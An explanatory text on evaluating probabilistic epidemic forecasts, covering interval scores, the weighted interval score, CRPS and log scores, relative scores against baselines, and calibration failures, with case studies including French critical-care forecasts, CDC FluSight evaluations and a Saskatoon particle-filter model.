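Which of the two intervals is better depends on how much the real counts vary. Suppose they are normally distributed around 100. If their standard deviation is 10.2, the narrow interval has the right width, and the average scores are 48 for the narrow interval and 120 for the wide one. If it is 30.6, the wide interval has the right width, and the averages are 418 for the narrow interval and 143 for the wide one. The agency can't tell from a single day's score which case applies, so it has to average scores over many forecasts.

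### Scores for a whole distribution

The weighted interval score (WIS) combines the median $m$ with $K$ intervals at different levels:

$$WIS = \frac{1}{K+\frac12}\left(\frac12\,|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,IS_{\alpha_k}(F,y)\right)$$

The weight $\alpha_k/2$ cancels the factor $2/\alpha_k$, so each admission by which the observed count falls outside an interval adds one point to the sum, whatever the interval's level. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub used 11 intervals, with levels from 10% to 98%. With no intervals, the WIS equals the absolute error of the median. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* used this property to compare models that gave only a central forecast with those that gave full distributions.

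As the number of evenly spaced intervals grows, the WIS approaches the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

$$CRPS(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(x)-\mathbf 1(x\ge y)\big)^2\,dx = E|X-y| - \tfrac12 E|X-X'|$$

Here $X$ and $X'$ are two independent draws from the forecast. The second form suits a particle filter because it needs only the simulated counts. If three particles give 4, 8 and 12 admissions and hospitals report 10, the average distance from the report is 3.33. The average distance between two draws is 3.56, and half of that is 1.78, so the CRPS is 3.33 − 1.78 = 1.56.

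The logarithmic score uses only the probability that the forecast gave to the count that occurred:

$$\log S(F,y) = -\log p_y$$

Some works define the logarithmic score without the minus sign, so that higher is better. With the minus sign, the logarithmic scores of all the next-day forecasts sum to the negative logarithm of the particle filter's marginal likelihood.

The table shows these scores for the earlier example, but both forecasts are now full normal distributions centred on 100. The WIS uses the median and the 50% and 95% intervals.

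| Score | Wide forecast, 110 observed | Narrow forecast, 110 observed | Wide forecast, 130 observed | Narrow forecast, 130 observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% interval score | 120 | 40 | 120 | 440 |
| WIS | 7.4 | 5.0 | 15.0 | 21.0 |
| CRPS | 8.4 | 6.0 | 18.0 | 24.3 |
| Logarithmic score | 4.4 | 3.7 | 4.8 | 7.6 |
| Absolute error of the median | 10 | 10 | 30 | 30 |

The narrow forecast does better than the wide one on all four uncertainty scores when the observed value is 110, and worse when it is 130. The WIS and CRPS penalize the narrow forecast's miss at 130 much less than the 95% interval score does.

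Adding up the width terms and the two kinds of penalty separately shows why a model scored as it did. Bracher and colleagues compared two statistical models' one-week-ahead forecasts of influenza activity in the 2016–17 season. The models' intervals were about equally wide, but one model had larger penalties for misses and an average WIS of 0.35 percentage points, against 0.25 for the other. The better-scoring model's 80% intervals contained every observation and the other model's contained 88%, so ranking the models by how close their coverage was to 80% would have reversed the order.

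The logarithmic score and the WIS can also disagree after a large surprise. Bracher and colleagues consider two negative binomial forecasts of hospital beds, one with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, the other with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. If 190 patients then need beds, the logarithmic score slightly favours the first forecast, 9.37 to 9.69, because its wider spread gave 190 about 1.4 times the probability that the second did. The WIS favours the second, 88.9 to 105.3, according to the corrected values that Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2022) reported in *Correction*.

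The second forecast was arguably more useful to a bed planner. Its 95% quantile was 128 beds and the first's was 118, so a hospital that prepared for that level would have been ten beds less short. An agency that wants to know which model gave extreme events a realistic probability has more reason to use the logarithmic score. That score becomes infinite if the forecast gave the outcome zero probability, which can easily happen if the agency estimates $p_y$ as the share of particles that produced exactly that count. Averaging the observation model's probability of that count over the particles avoids this. FluSight instead capped the penalty at 10, which made the score improper.

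### What root mean square error leaves out

For $N$ central forecasts $\hat y_i$, the root mean square error is

$$RMSE = \sqrt{\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N(\hat y_i-y_i)^2}$$

Like the absolute error in the table, RMSE is the same for the wide and the narrow forecast because it depends only on the forecast's centre. An agency could halve or double the width of all its intervals without changing the RMSE, so an RMSE of 10 admissions is compatible with intervals that are the right width, far too narrow or uselessly wide.

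Squaring also makes a few large errors count heavily. If nine forecasts are off by 5 admissions and one is off by 50, the RMSE is 16.5, while the mean absolute error is 9.5. The RMSE penalizes forecasts equally for being too high or too low, though a hospital is worse off with ten beds too few than with ten too many.

Averaging the squared error over all the particles, as in the Manitoba influenza test, does not solve the problem, because a forecaster would then get the best expected score by reporting no uncertainty. It is reasonable to report the mean squared error alongside coverage and the WIS, as *GrowthPredict*, a toolbox for fitting growth curves to epidemics, does.

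### Large places, peaks and several streams

The WIS and CRPS are in the units of the data, so scores are generally larger where counts are larger. In the next table, two models forecast one day's admissions in a large and a small province. For simplicity, the forecasts are single numbers, so the score is the absolute error.

| | Large province | Small province | Total error | Total error on a log scale |
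|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 1,000 | 20 | | |
| Model A's forecast | 900 | 20 | 100 | 0.11 |
| Model B's forecast | 950 | 40 | 70 | 0.72 |

Model B scores better on raw counts, even though it predicts twice the actual admissions in the small province. Model A scores clearly better on the log scale, which replaces each observed or forecast count $y$ with $\log(y+1)$. Large counts also dominate raw-scale scores over time in a single place, so a few weeks around the peak can determine a model's average score for the whole year.

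A log transformation makes errors approximately relative, and it penalizes a forecast that is too low more than one that is too high by the same number. If 100 people are admitted, forecasts of 50 and 150 are equally wrong on the raw scale, but on the log scale the low forecast has an error of 0.68 and the high one 0.40. The transformation also gives a lot of weight to very small counts. Forecasting no admissions when three people are admitted gives about the same error as forecasting 250 when 1,000 are admitted.

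The better scale depends on the purpose. Hospital capacity is a fixed number of beds, so a bed planner has good reason to score raw counts and let the peak dominate the score. The log scale is better for testing whether a model captures growth and decline equally well in places of different sizes. Agencies can calculate both scores from the same stored intervals, because the quantile of a log count is the log of the quantile.

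When absolute errors are added across several streams, the stream with the largest counts can dominate the total. Suppose a region has 2,000 cases, 30 intensive-care patients and 5 deaths a day, and a model is off by 10% on each. The errors are 200, 3 and 0.5, so cases make up 98% of the total. Reducing the case error by 2% would offset a doubling of the intensive-care error.

The agency therefore has to choose weights. Scoring on the log scale is also a choice, since it gives a 10% error about the same weight in every stream, and a hospital manager might reject it. Any positive weights keep the total score proper if the agency fixes them before seeing the results. Publishing each stream's score lets readers apply their own weights.

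Bracher and colleagues recommend looking at each horizon separately, because scores for distant days tend to vary more and can dominate an average. A hospital also learns little about peak demand from scores for individual days or weeks. One remedy Bracher and colleagues suggest is to forecast and score the highest weekly count in a moving window. With a particle filter, an agency can take this maximum from each simulated epidemic and use the quantiles of those maxima as the forecast.

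### Relative scores and baselines

A WIS of 15 admissions might be excellent during a wave and terrible in a quiet month. To judge it, modellers divide it by the score of a simple baseline forecast for the same days:

$$\text{relative WIS} = \frac{\text{average WIS of the model}}{\text{average WIS of the baseline}}$$

A value below 1 means the model did better than the baseline. The most common baseline is the last observed count, carried forward unchanged.

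The baseline needs a distribution as well as a central value. To forecast wind speed two hours ahead, Gneiting and colleagues took the latest reading and added each of the 19 most recent errors from forecasting no change. A hospital could do the same with admissions. If it has 30 today and recent 14-day changes include −6, +2 and +11, its forecast distribution would include 24, 32 and 41. In the wind data, the baseline's 90% intervals contained 89.2% of outcomes, and the most elaborate method's contained 88.4%. A baseline can therefore be as well calibrated as a sophisticated model, so good coverage alone does not show that a model is worth running.

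The relative score also depends on the period evaluated. Suppose the model's average score is 2.2 and the baseline's is 2.0 in a quiet month, then 20 and 30 in an equally long wave. The relative scores are 1.10 and 0.67, but the relative score for the two months together is 0.69, because the wave's larger scores dominate both averages. A model with a good relative score over a year may therefore have done no better than the baseline for most of it.

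Missing forecasts can distort the comparison further. If a team submits forecasts only in quiet weeks, its average score will look good next to a baseline scored in every week. Johansson (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, adjusted for this when evaluating about 9.7 million forecasts from 24 teams. Most of the models beat a naive baseline, and their advantage was generally larger for states than for counties. Small places are harder to forecast than their baseline score suggests, perhaps because more of the error there is random variation that no model can predict.

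### Critical-care occupancy in France

*Real-time forecasting of COVID-19-related hospital strain in France* (Massey, Boennec and colleagues, 2024) compares a compartmental model, COVIDici, with three statistical baselines. COVIDici tracked how long each group of patients had been infected or in hospital, and the team fitted it by MCMC to daily critical-care admissions. They evaluated the weekly forecasts of occupied critical-care beds that the model had produced in real time from January to December 2021, for 13 regions and for metropolitan France as a whole.

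The first baseline, a naive forecast, carried the last value forward. The second was an autoregression that used values from the previous 21 days. The third combined exponential smoothing with an ARIMA model, a standard method that extrapolates from a series' own past. The table gives the number of areas where the median absolute error differed at the 90% confidence level.

| Comparison | Two weeks ahead | Four weeks ahead |
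|---|---|---|
| COVIDici better than the naive forecast | 4 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| COVIDici worse than the smoothing and ARIMA combination | 5 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| COVIDici better than at least one baseline | 4 of 14 | 7 of 14 |

In the other ten areas, the two-week results were too uncertain to show whether COVIDici or the naive forecast was better. The weak two-week result may have arisen because COVIDici estimated infections only from hospital data, which lag infections by nearly two weeks and so hardly reflected recent changes in transmission. Bed occupancy also changes slowly, so the naive forecast, which repeats the last value, is hard to beat over a short period. By four weeks, the naive forecast is badly out of date whenever a wave is growing or shrinking.

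Massey and colleagues call the improvement at four weeks modest, and the evidence for it is weaker than the confidence levels suggest. All ten significant differences at four weeks favoured COVIDici, which would be unlikely by chance if the comparisons were independent. They are not, because neighbouring regions had waves at similar times and the national figure is the sum of the regional ones. The team also resampled forecast dates as if they were independent, even though four-week forecasts made a week apart overlap.

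With 38 forecast dates, a model could also make very large errors on ten of them without much effect on its median error. The median mostly reflects performance between waves, while COVIDici's largest errors came around the peaks and troughs.

The model did worse when the score included uncertainty. Its published ranges were credible intervals, not prediction intervals, and were far too narrow. At two weeks, it did not beat any baseline on the median weighted interval score (WIS), and at least one baseline beat it in 10 of the 14 areas. Wider intervals might have changed that result without any change to the epidemic model.

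The team also scored forecasts of overload, meaning occupancy above a given share of its first-wave peak. On dates when overload occurred, COVIDici's four-week forecasts beat the naive forecast and the autoregression at most thresholds and roughly matched the combination of smoothing and ARIMA. The autoregression had scored fairly well on the WIS but failed to predict overload. Scoring only the overloaded dates favours models that predict overload too often, so the team reported the remaining dates separately.

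### Influenza in the United States, 2025–26

CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) covers weekly forecasts of influenza hospital admissions for the 50 states, Washington, D.C., and the United States as a whole. Between November 2025 and May 2026, 34 teams submitted forecasts from 53 models. The evaluation includes the 39 models that supplied at least 75% of the requested forecasts and ranks them mainly by relative WIS against a baseline that carries the previous week's admissions forward.

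The FluSight ensemble, which takes the median of the submitted forecasts, ranked 7th. It was one of 12 models, out of 39, that beat the baseline in all 52 jurisdictions. A model can beat the baseline overall but fail to do so in some jurisdictions, so this count is not directly comparable with the one for the 2021–22 season, when 6 of 23 models beat the baseline across all weeks and locations combined, according to *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024).

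The CDC classified the models as statistical, mechanistic, artificial intelligence or machine learning, or ensemble. Compartmental models are mechanistic. Shamsi (2026) reported in *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations* that Google's AI model ranked first.

A single first-place finish is weak evidence about a whole class of models. *A Decade of the Center for Disease Control and Prevention′s FluSight* compares the classes over ten earlier seasons, from 2014–15 to 2024–25, with a gap in 2020–21. No class was consistently best. Statistical models generally did better than mechanistic and machine-learning models in the seasons up to 2019–20, when the target was the level of influenza-like illness. After the target changed to hospital admissions, there was no consistent difference. Teams that had taken part for more years tended to have more accurate forecasts, so some of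 a method's apparent advantage may come from the experience of the teams using it.

A model's ranking can also change from one season to the next. Influpaint, a machine-learning model that adapts techniques for filling in missing parts of images, had a relative WIS of 1.10 in 2023–24, worse than the baseline. Its 50% intervals contained only 28.7% of observations, and its 90% intervals contained 71.7%. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) reports that Influpaint was among the top models in 2024–25, after its developers improved the training data and the algorithm.

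The main argument for using an ensemble is that an agency choosing a model in November doesn't know which one will rank first the following May. The FluSight ensemble was among the top performers in each of the ten earlier seasons. Funk (2026) found in European COVID-19 forecasts that adding more models made an ensemble more accurate and more stable, while selecting models with better past results brought no particular advantage. However, *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season* (Schienle, 2026) reports that an ensemble of up to eight models was among the best forecasts but did not consistently beat the individual models, most of which did beat simple benchmarks.

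## What good coverage does not establish

Suppose an agency's 95% intervals contained 95% of the hospital admission counts over the past year. This good average coverage would not establish that the model is right, or that the agency can trust it next time, including its estimates of hidden infections and of what a lockdown would do.

Even a method that never estimates infections can have good coverage. *Synthetic method of analogues for emerging infectious disease forecasting* describes a method that compares recent counts with similar stretches of synthetic epidemics. Its COVID-19 forecast intervals contained close to the stated share of observations when pooled over all US states and horizons of one to four weeks. This good coverage provides no evidence about how many people were infected or why the counts rose.

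### Coverage in quiet periods and in waves

If 95% intervals contain 98% of counts on 90% of days and 68% on the other 10%, their average coverage is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 68% = 95%. If the errors are normally distributed, the intervals are about 19% too wide on most days and only about half as wide as they should be on the other 10%. If those days come at the start of epidemic waves, the intervals are too narrow when the agency most needs the forecasts.

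Johansson found even larger failures in the evaluation of about 9.7 million US case forecasts. Coverage of 95% intervals fell below 50% in the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. In November 2020, coverage for the Forecast Hub's ensemble, which took the median of the submitted forecasts, was below 50% even one week ahead. After repeated failures of this kind, CDC stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set it posted, reported cases fell outside the 95% intervals in most places at every horizon.

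In this case there was some warning in the averages. Only one team's 95% intervals contained at least 90% of observations at each of the county, state and national levels, and the lowest coverage was 23%. That team's model, LNQ-ens1, combined machine-learning models and had close to the stated coverage in every phase of the epidemic. But the team stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, before the Delta wave, so nobody knows whether its coverage would have stayed close to the stated level.

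The German forecasting hub is a better example of how good average coverage can hide a failure. Schienle reports that the hub's forecasts for the 2024–25 season were well calibrated overall, but that many models predicted curves that were too flat and turned down too early. For example, forecasts of hospital admissions with severe respiratory infections turned down in late January, but actual admissions didn't turn down until mid-February. A season has many ordinary weeks and only one main peak, so errors around the peak have little effect on average coverage. One peak is also weak evidence of how well these models predict peaks in general.

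US influenza forecast intervals also contained too few observations. According to *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained 83.7% of observations four weeks ahead in the first season and 77.9% in the second. Between October 2022 and January 2023, when admissions rose rapidly and then peaked, coverage stayed above 80% for only one model, which used human judgement.

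Average coverage can also hide differences between places. *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2026) evaluates forecasts for 26 European countries. The forecast intervals were reliable overall but tended to be too narrow, especially in some countries.

An agency can find such failures by reporting coverage separately for each phase of the epidemic, but it has to define the phases carefully, because selecting forecasts by their outcomes can make good coverage look poor. Suppose a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, and a critic checks only the outcomes that landed in the top tenth of the forecast distribution. The 2.5% of all outcomes that fall above the 95% interval make up a quarter of this group, so coverage within it is only 75%.

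*Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) shows that selecting cases by their outcomes in this way can discredit even the most skilful forecasts. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that such selection also rewards exaggeration. If people check forecasts only after a disaster, a forecaster who keeps predicting disasters is not penalised for the false alarms.

This objection partly applies to the US evaluation. Johansson assigned each week to a phase using estimates of R for the week being forecast, and counted it as growth if R had a 90% probability of being above 1. Some forecasts were therefore in the growth group because cases had risen unexpectedly, which would lower coverage even for a good forecaster. But this can't explain the whole failure. A calibrated forecaster's 95% intervals miss only 5% of outcomes overall, so if a third of weeks were growth weeks, coverage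 in those weeks would be at least 85% even if every miss fell there.

A fairer definition of the phase uses only what the agency knew at the forecast origin. With a particle filter, the agency could call an epidemic "growing" if particles with R above 1 had at least 90% of the weight that day. It should use the estimate of R archived at the time, because later data will have changed the current one.

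This doesn't work for peaks, which people can recognise only afterwards. Instead, the agency can group its forecasts by the chance they gave of a peak within two weeks, such as 20% to 30%, and count how often a peak followed in each group. It will need records from many waves or regions to do this well.

### Observed counts and hidden infections

The table shows two possible versions of an epidemic in a province of one million people. In both, R is 1 today, and each infection leads to new ones about five days later. The last row assumes people's contacts stay the same.

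| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| New infections per day | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Share of infections detected | 40% | 20% |
| Reported cases per day | 400 | 400 |
| Population already infected | 2% | 4% |
| Expected cases on day 14 | 392 | 384 |

Both forecasts fall slightly as more people become immune. They differ by eight cases, well below the Poisson standard deviation of about 20, so one day's count isn't enough to tell the versions apart. Hospital admissions don't help if the share of infections that lead to admission is also unknown, since 2% of infections in version A and 1% in version B both give 20 admissions a day.

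The two versions' expected case counts diverge as susceptible people become scarcer. If 30% of people have already had the infection in version A and 60% in version B, expected cases on day 14 are 389 in A and 362 in B. Even then, if the model allows transmission to change, a slightly higher transmission rate in version B could remove the difference.

At that stage the two versions still give similar 14-day forecasts, but they imply very different risks from ending restrictions. Suppose R0 is 2.8, as Knock and colleagues estimated for England, and contacts return to normal. With 30% of people immune, R would rise to 2.8 × 0.7 = 1.96, and infections would almost double every five days. With 60% immune, R would be only 1.12.

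Hespanha, Chinchilla and colleagues (2021), in *Forecasting COVID-19 Cases Based on a Parameter-Varying Stochastic SIR Model*, showed that in some models the ambiguity is exact, however far the epidemic has gone. Their model has susceptible, infectious and removed people. New infections per day are $\beta SI/N$, where $N$ is the population. A share $\phi$ of new infections becomes reported cases, and reported deaths are a share $\omega$ of infectious people. For any positive number $c$, the following changes leave expected cases and deaths the same:

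$$S \to cS, \quad I \to cI, \quad \phi \to \frac{\phi}{c}, \quad \omega \to \frac{\omega}{c}, \quad \beta \to \frac{\beta N'}{cN}$$

Here $N'$ is the new value for the population, which the modeller can also choose freely. With $c = 2$, the model has twice as many new infections, but the share reported is half as large. If the modeller rescales the random changes to match, the whole probability distribution of past and future counts stays the same. The data therefore can't determine $c$, and the model is *unidentifiable*. But the forecasts don't depend on $c$ either, so they can still be reliable.

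The exact result holds only when the population and the number of people already immune are unknown. If modellers know the population and know that everyone was susceptible at the start, they can in principle determine the number of infections. But this may take a long time, as the example with versions A and B shows.

Hespanha and colleagues dealt with the ambiguity by setting the initial reporting rate to 100%. When reporting later improved, the estimated rate rose above 100%, which is impossible but did not affect the forecasts. They ran the model more than 4,500 times, using only past data each time, to forecast cases and deaths in 144 countries and regions up to 21 days ahead during 2020. In the places they describe, most later death and case counts fell inside the 95% intervals, with more exceptions for cases. They judged this from graphs of smoothed data and did not report a coverage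 percentage.

#### Checking against independent surveys

To check a model's estimate of hidden infections, an agency needs data that the model has not used. A serology survey tests a sample of people for antibodies, which show past infection, while a prevalence survey tests a sample for current infection. Neither depends on who chose to seek a test. In Singapore, a separate antibody study matched Ong and colleagues' estimate that 13% had been infected.

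Surveys also have errors. Suppose 1,000 people take an antibody test that detects 90% of past infections and correctly gives a negative result to 98% of people who were never infected. The expected number of positives is 38 under version A, where 2% of people have been infected, and 55 under version B, where 4% have. The standard deviation is six or seven, so the agency could usually distinguish the two versions. But if the share of correct negatives could be anywhere from 97% to 99%, the expected number could be 47 under version A (at 97%) and 46 under version B (at 99%), and the agency could not tell from the survey which version was right.

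Hespanha and colleagues suggest that counts of asymptomatic cases or of people who tested negative could also remove the ambiguity. Using either would require assumptions about who gets tested.

Agreement between two methods is weaker evidence, because both may use the same data. Storvik and colleagues compared their estimates of R, based only on positive tests, with those from EpiEstim, a widely used program that estimates R from case counts. The estimates generally agreed well, but EpiEstim's intervals were much narrower. Nobody observes R, so case counts don't directly show which width is right.

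#### Checking against simulated epidemics

In a simulated epidemic, modellers know the true number of infections and the true R. Storvik and colleagues took one estimate of R in Norway as the truth, used it to simulate 20 epidemics with hospital and test data, and re-estimated R from each simulated dataset. They report that the filter captured the main rises and falls in R but did worse in July and August 2020, when R was unstable.

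Whiteley and Rimella (2021), in *Inference in Stochastic Epidemic Models via Multinomial Approximations*, measured the coverage of hidden compartments directly. Instead of using particles, they approximated the numbers in all compartments with a multinomial distribution. Using a model of the 1995 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo, they simulated 20,000 200-day epidemics at each of three population sizes from 500 to 5 million. On every day, the 95% intervals for each compartment contained the true number in 97% to 100% of the simulations. They concluded that the approximation tends to overstate uncertainty.

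The 97% average may also hide lower coverage in the epidemics that spread. Under the paper's starting conditions, about 37% of the simulated epidemics would begin with nobody infected, and in about another third the infection would die out early. The number of infectious people is easy to estimate when it is zero. If coverage was 100% in those 70% of simulations, it was only about 90% in the rest.

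The filter also used the true parameter values and simulated data that included about 92% of new cases and 75% of deaths, which is better information than is usually available in a real epidemic.

Both tests simulated epidemics from the same model that the filter assumed, so they could reveal errors in the calculation but not in the model. In Norway's real data, the estimates of R with and without test data were somewhat misaligned, and Storvik and colleagues suspected that the real delays had changed over time while the model kept them constant. To find out how much such changes matter, modellers could simulate epidemics in which the delays shorten or the detection rate halves, and give the data to a filter that assumes both are constant.

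### Several streams and days together

Suppose an agency forecasts a 10% chance that its wards will be full on day 14 and a 10% chance that intensive care will be full, and both probabilities are correct. If the two events are independent, both units will be full 1% of the time. If patient numbers in the two units are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8, both will be full 5.6% of the time. Coverage checked separately for each unit is the same in either case, so it can't show whether a forecast of the combined risk is right.

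A particle filter gives a joint forecast because each particle predicts both patient numbers from the same infections. The agency can count the particles in which both units are full, but the result depends on the model. More infections raise both patient numbers, whereas a larger share of patients needing intensive care raises one and lowers the other. The Saskatchewan model fixes that share at 23%, which leaves out uncertainty about it, so the model may overstate how often both units fill up together.

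Even if the forecast intervals for each day have good coverage, they don't give the chance of running out of beds at least once in the next 14 days. Suppose the chance of running out is 2.5% on each day. The chance of running out at least once is 30% if the days are independent, but only 2.5% if a shortage would last for all 14 days. Bed occupancy changes slowly, so the real figure is probably closer to 2.5%.

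An agency can test the joint forecast by checking a combined quantity, such as the total number of occupied beds. Suppose the forecast standard deviation is 10 for ward patients and 5 for intensive-care patients, and the true correlation between the two counts is 0.8. The total then has a standard deviation of 14.3. A model that treats the counts as independent would use 11.2, and its 95% interval for the total would contain only 87% of outcomes, even though its intervals for each unit were correct.

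This check needs less data than counting the days on which both units are full. Even if that happens 5.6% of the time, the agency would expect to see it only five or six times in 100 separate 14-day periods, which span almost four years. The agency should choose the combined quantities in advance, because if it tries enough of them, some will look bad by chance. Totals, the highest occupancy over the 14 days and the date of the peak are all useful for planning.

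Many forecast archives don't contain enough information for these checks. Teams in the US Forecast Hub submitted seven quantiles of the case forecast for each week and place, which aren't enough to calculate the probability that cases would pass a threshold in two neighbouring states at once. Hespanha and colleagues' method calculates how the errors in different quantities vary together, but they published a separate interval for each quantity.

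### Coverage from wider intervals

An agency can always raise coverage by widening its intervals. In the example with 98% coverage on nine days in ten and 68% on the tenth, doubling the width of every interval would raise coverage on the tenth day to about 95%, but it would make the intervals on the other days more than twice as wide as necessary. It would be better to widen only the intervals for forecasts made when the epidemic was changing quickly, if the agency can recognise those times.

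A model can also produce wide intervals because one of its assumptions is wrong. Hespanha and colleagues tested a version in which transmission changed over time but the share of infections reported did not, although testing changed a great deal in 2020. This version could still fit the data, but usually only with a lot of noise or very erratic transmission, so its intervals were wider than those of a version with a changing reporting rate. An agency that looked only at coverage might have missed the mistake.

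However, when the team also let the death rate change, the forecasts were generally less accurate and their intervals wider. Keeping the rate constant did not add many misses.

Wide intervals can be justified, because the future is sometimes that uncertain. Johansson found that the US baseline, which predicted no change in cases, beat most teams during growth and decline only because its intervals were wider. The weighted interval score penalises width, but the teams' intervals were so narrow that the penalties for their misses were larger. According to the paper's summary, most case forecasts beat the baseline, but in the detailed results only seven of 22 models did so for states and 11 for the country as a whole.

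Hespanha and colleagues argue that managers need the upper limit of the interval more than the central forecast, because it tells them what to prepare for. Some of their forecasts, such as those for deaths in Germany in June 2020, were inaccurate but had intervals wide enough to contain the later counts. A wide interval is a useful warning if a hospital can keep extra beds in reserve cheaply. But if preparing for the upper limit means cancelling operations, the hospital also needs to know how likely that number is.

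### New policies and reactions to forecasts

A good forecasting record under present policy does not show that a model can predict the effect of a different policy. Suppose two models both estimate that R is 1.2, but one attributes 20% of transmission to schools and the other 50%. If schools stay open, both predict that infections will grow by 44% over two generations. If schools close and nothing else changes, R falls to 0.96 in the first model and 0.6 in the second. After two generations, infections would be at 92% of their present level in the first model and 36% in the second. Years of accurate forecasts with schools open would not show which model is right. The same limit applies to Saskatchewan's intervention runs.

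If the government closes schools, the agency can compare both predictions with what happens. One closure may not show which prediction is right, because people may change their behaviour anyway and other measures often start at the same time. Closures on different dates in different regions provide better evidence, especially if the dates didn't depend on how fast the local epidemic was growing.

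Even routine forecasts contain assumptions about policy. Only three of the 26 models in the US evaluation assumed that social distancing or other behaviour would change during the forecast period. The others could allow for such changes only through the general uncertainty in their forecasts.

Forecasts can also change behaviour. Suppose a forecast that daily cases will double from 400 to 800 in two weeks leads a government to close bars, and cases reach only 500. The forecast was too high, but it may have been right about what would have happened without the closure. Similarly, if doctors expect the wards to fill up, they may admit only the sickest patients, and admissions will then be lower than forecast.

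Forecasts that prompted people to be careful would have turned out too high, so this effect can't explain the US failures during growth, when the teams generally predicted too few cases. The teams did predict too many cases during declines, and reactions to the forecasts may have contributed to that.

Norway's autoregression pulls R back towards 1, which in effect builds in the government's quick reactions. Starting from an R of 1.5, the median forecast is for infections to grow by only about 2% over two generations, compared with 125% if R stayed constant. Good coverage would support this forecast only as long as the government keeps reacting in the same way. If ministers concluded from the forecast that no new restrictions were needed, they would remove one of the reasons for expecting R to fall.

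When a forecast misses, it is hard to tell afterwards how much of the error came from the model and how much from a change in policy. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* covers October to December 2020, when both interventions and testing rules changed. The organisers registered their evaluation plan four days before the first forecasts, so they could not choose the tests to suit the results. Forecast intervals were generally too narrow. Several models beat a simple baseline for deaths up to four weeks ahead, but for cases only at shorter horizons. One likely reason is that most deaths over the next few weeks result from infections that have already happened, so a new policy takes longer to affect deaths than cases.

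It is better to score every forecast, including those that a new policy interrupted. Governments tend to act when an epidemic is growing faster than expected, so leaving out the interrupted forecasts would remove many of the worst misses. It also helps to record the date of each policy change and report separately on forecasts made after the agency knew that a change was coming.

Two-week forecasts of hospital admissions also depend largely on past infections, so they are less likely than case forecasts to fail because of a new policy. For the same reason, they are a weaker test of whether the model can predict future transmission.

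## What systems in use have recorded

Developers in six countries have published forecasts from models they built and ran during an epidemic. Their tests range from a single two-week forecast in Australia to more than 400 overlapping ones in Saskatoon, Canada.

Li and colleagues report that their Saskatchewan model, in regular use from June 2020, served 17 jurisdictions across Canada. The team also produced reports for First Nations reserves in six provinces from November 2020 to March 2022. *EpiBeds* (Overton, Pellis and colleagues, 2022) describes a model of the same name that gave Britain's National Health Service weekly forecasts of admissions and occupied beds. *Continuously Updated Forecasting of SARS-CoV-2 in a Regional Health System* (Finch and colleagues, 2022) describes a particle filter at Kaiser Permanente, an American organisation that insures its members and provides their health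 care. Managers in its Mid-Atlantic region, which had about 615,000 adult members, used the forecasts to ration protective equipment, set staffing levels and reschedule operations.

These records show that an agency can run such a model daily or weekly for a year or more. They are weak evidence that its forecasts are accurate, because managers may keep using a forecast when they have nothing better.

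### Most observations inside the 50% boxes

Li and colleagues tested their model on Saskatoon data from 22 February 2020 to 31 July 2021. For each day from day 100 (about 1 June 2020), they ran it forward by 1, 7 and 14 days. The table shows some of the root mean square errors, which they normalised to make streams of different sizes comparable.

| Stream | 1 day | 7 days | 14 days | Increase from 1 to 14 days |
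|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily reported cases | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 34% |
| Ward census | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 17% |
| Intensive-care census | 1.15 | 1.18 | 1.24 | 7% |
| Cumulative intensive-care admissions | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 2% |

The error for daily cases grows with the horizon, as expected, but the error for cumulative intensive-care admissions hardly grows. Tomorrow's running total can differ from today's only by one day's admissions, so nearly all of the error must already have been in the model's own total when the forecast began. An agency can avoid this starting error by adding the predicted new admissions to the reported total.

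The intensive-care census has a similar pattern. Since about 85% of tonight's patients will still be there tomorrow, tonight's count would be a hard forecast to beat one day ahead. The published table doesn't include that baseline, so readers can't tell whether the model beat it.

The claim that the forecasts were accurate rests mainly on box plots. Each box spans the middle half of the predictions, so about half of the observations should fall inside the boxes if the forecasts were well calibrated. Li and colleagues write that the "preponderance of observed data" fell inside them. If, for example, 80% did, the boxes would be 1.9 times as wide as they should be, assuming normal errors. Small counts could explain part of the excess over half, but its size can't be determined without a coverage table.

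It would not be surprising if the boxes were too wide. If the team added reporting noise with $r = 5$, the box for a forecast of 100 cases would run from about 67 to 125, even with no uncertainty about transmission. If real counts varied around 100 with a standard deviation of 15, about 94% of them would fall inside that box. The main text doesn't say whether the boxes include this noise. If they don't, fewer than half of the daily counts would fall inside the boxes even if the model were calibrated, so a clear majority inside would be even stronger evidence that the forecasts were too uncertain.

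The main text also doesn't specify which future test numbers, imported cases and vaccine doses the forecasts used. The team had the real figures by the time of the published test, and using them would have given the case forecasts an unfair advantage. The 7-day and 14-day boxes show averages over the whole window, not the count on the last day.

The test ends just before the Delta variant became dominant in Saskatoon and the team had to change the model's limits by hand. The results indicate that the model roughly followed cases and hospital use in one city for 14 months, but they don't establish how reliable its intervals are.

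### Interventions that nobody carried out

The same team used the model to estimate what public health measures would achieve. For each day from late September to late December 2020, the team ran the model with the contact rate halved, as a strict mask mandate might do. For each day from mid-March to mid-July 2021, it ran the model with the vaccination rate raised by 50%. Every run started from that day's particles and lasted 14 days, and the published boxes show average outcomes over those days.

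These results could not be checked against data, because Saskatoon did not halve its contacts or speed up its vaccinations on those dates. The halving of contacts was also an assumption, so the results are not evidence that a mask mandate would halve them.

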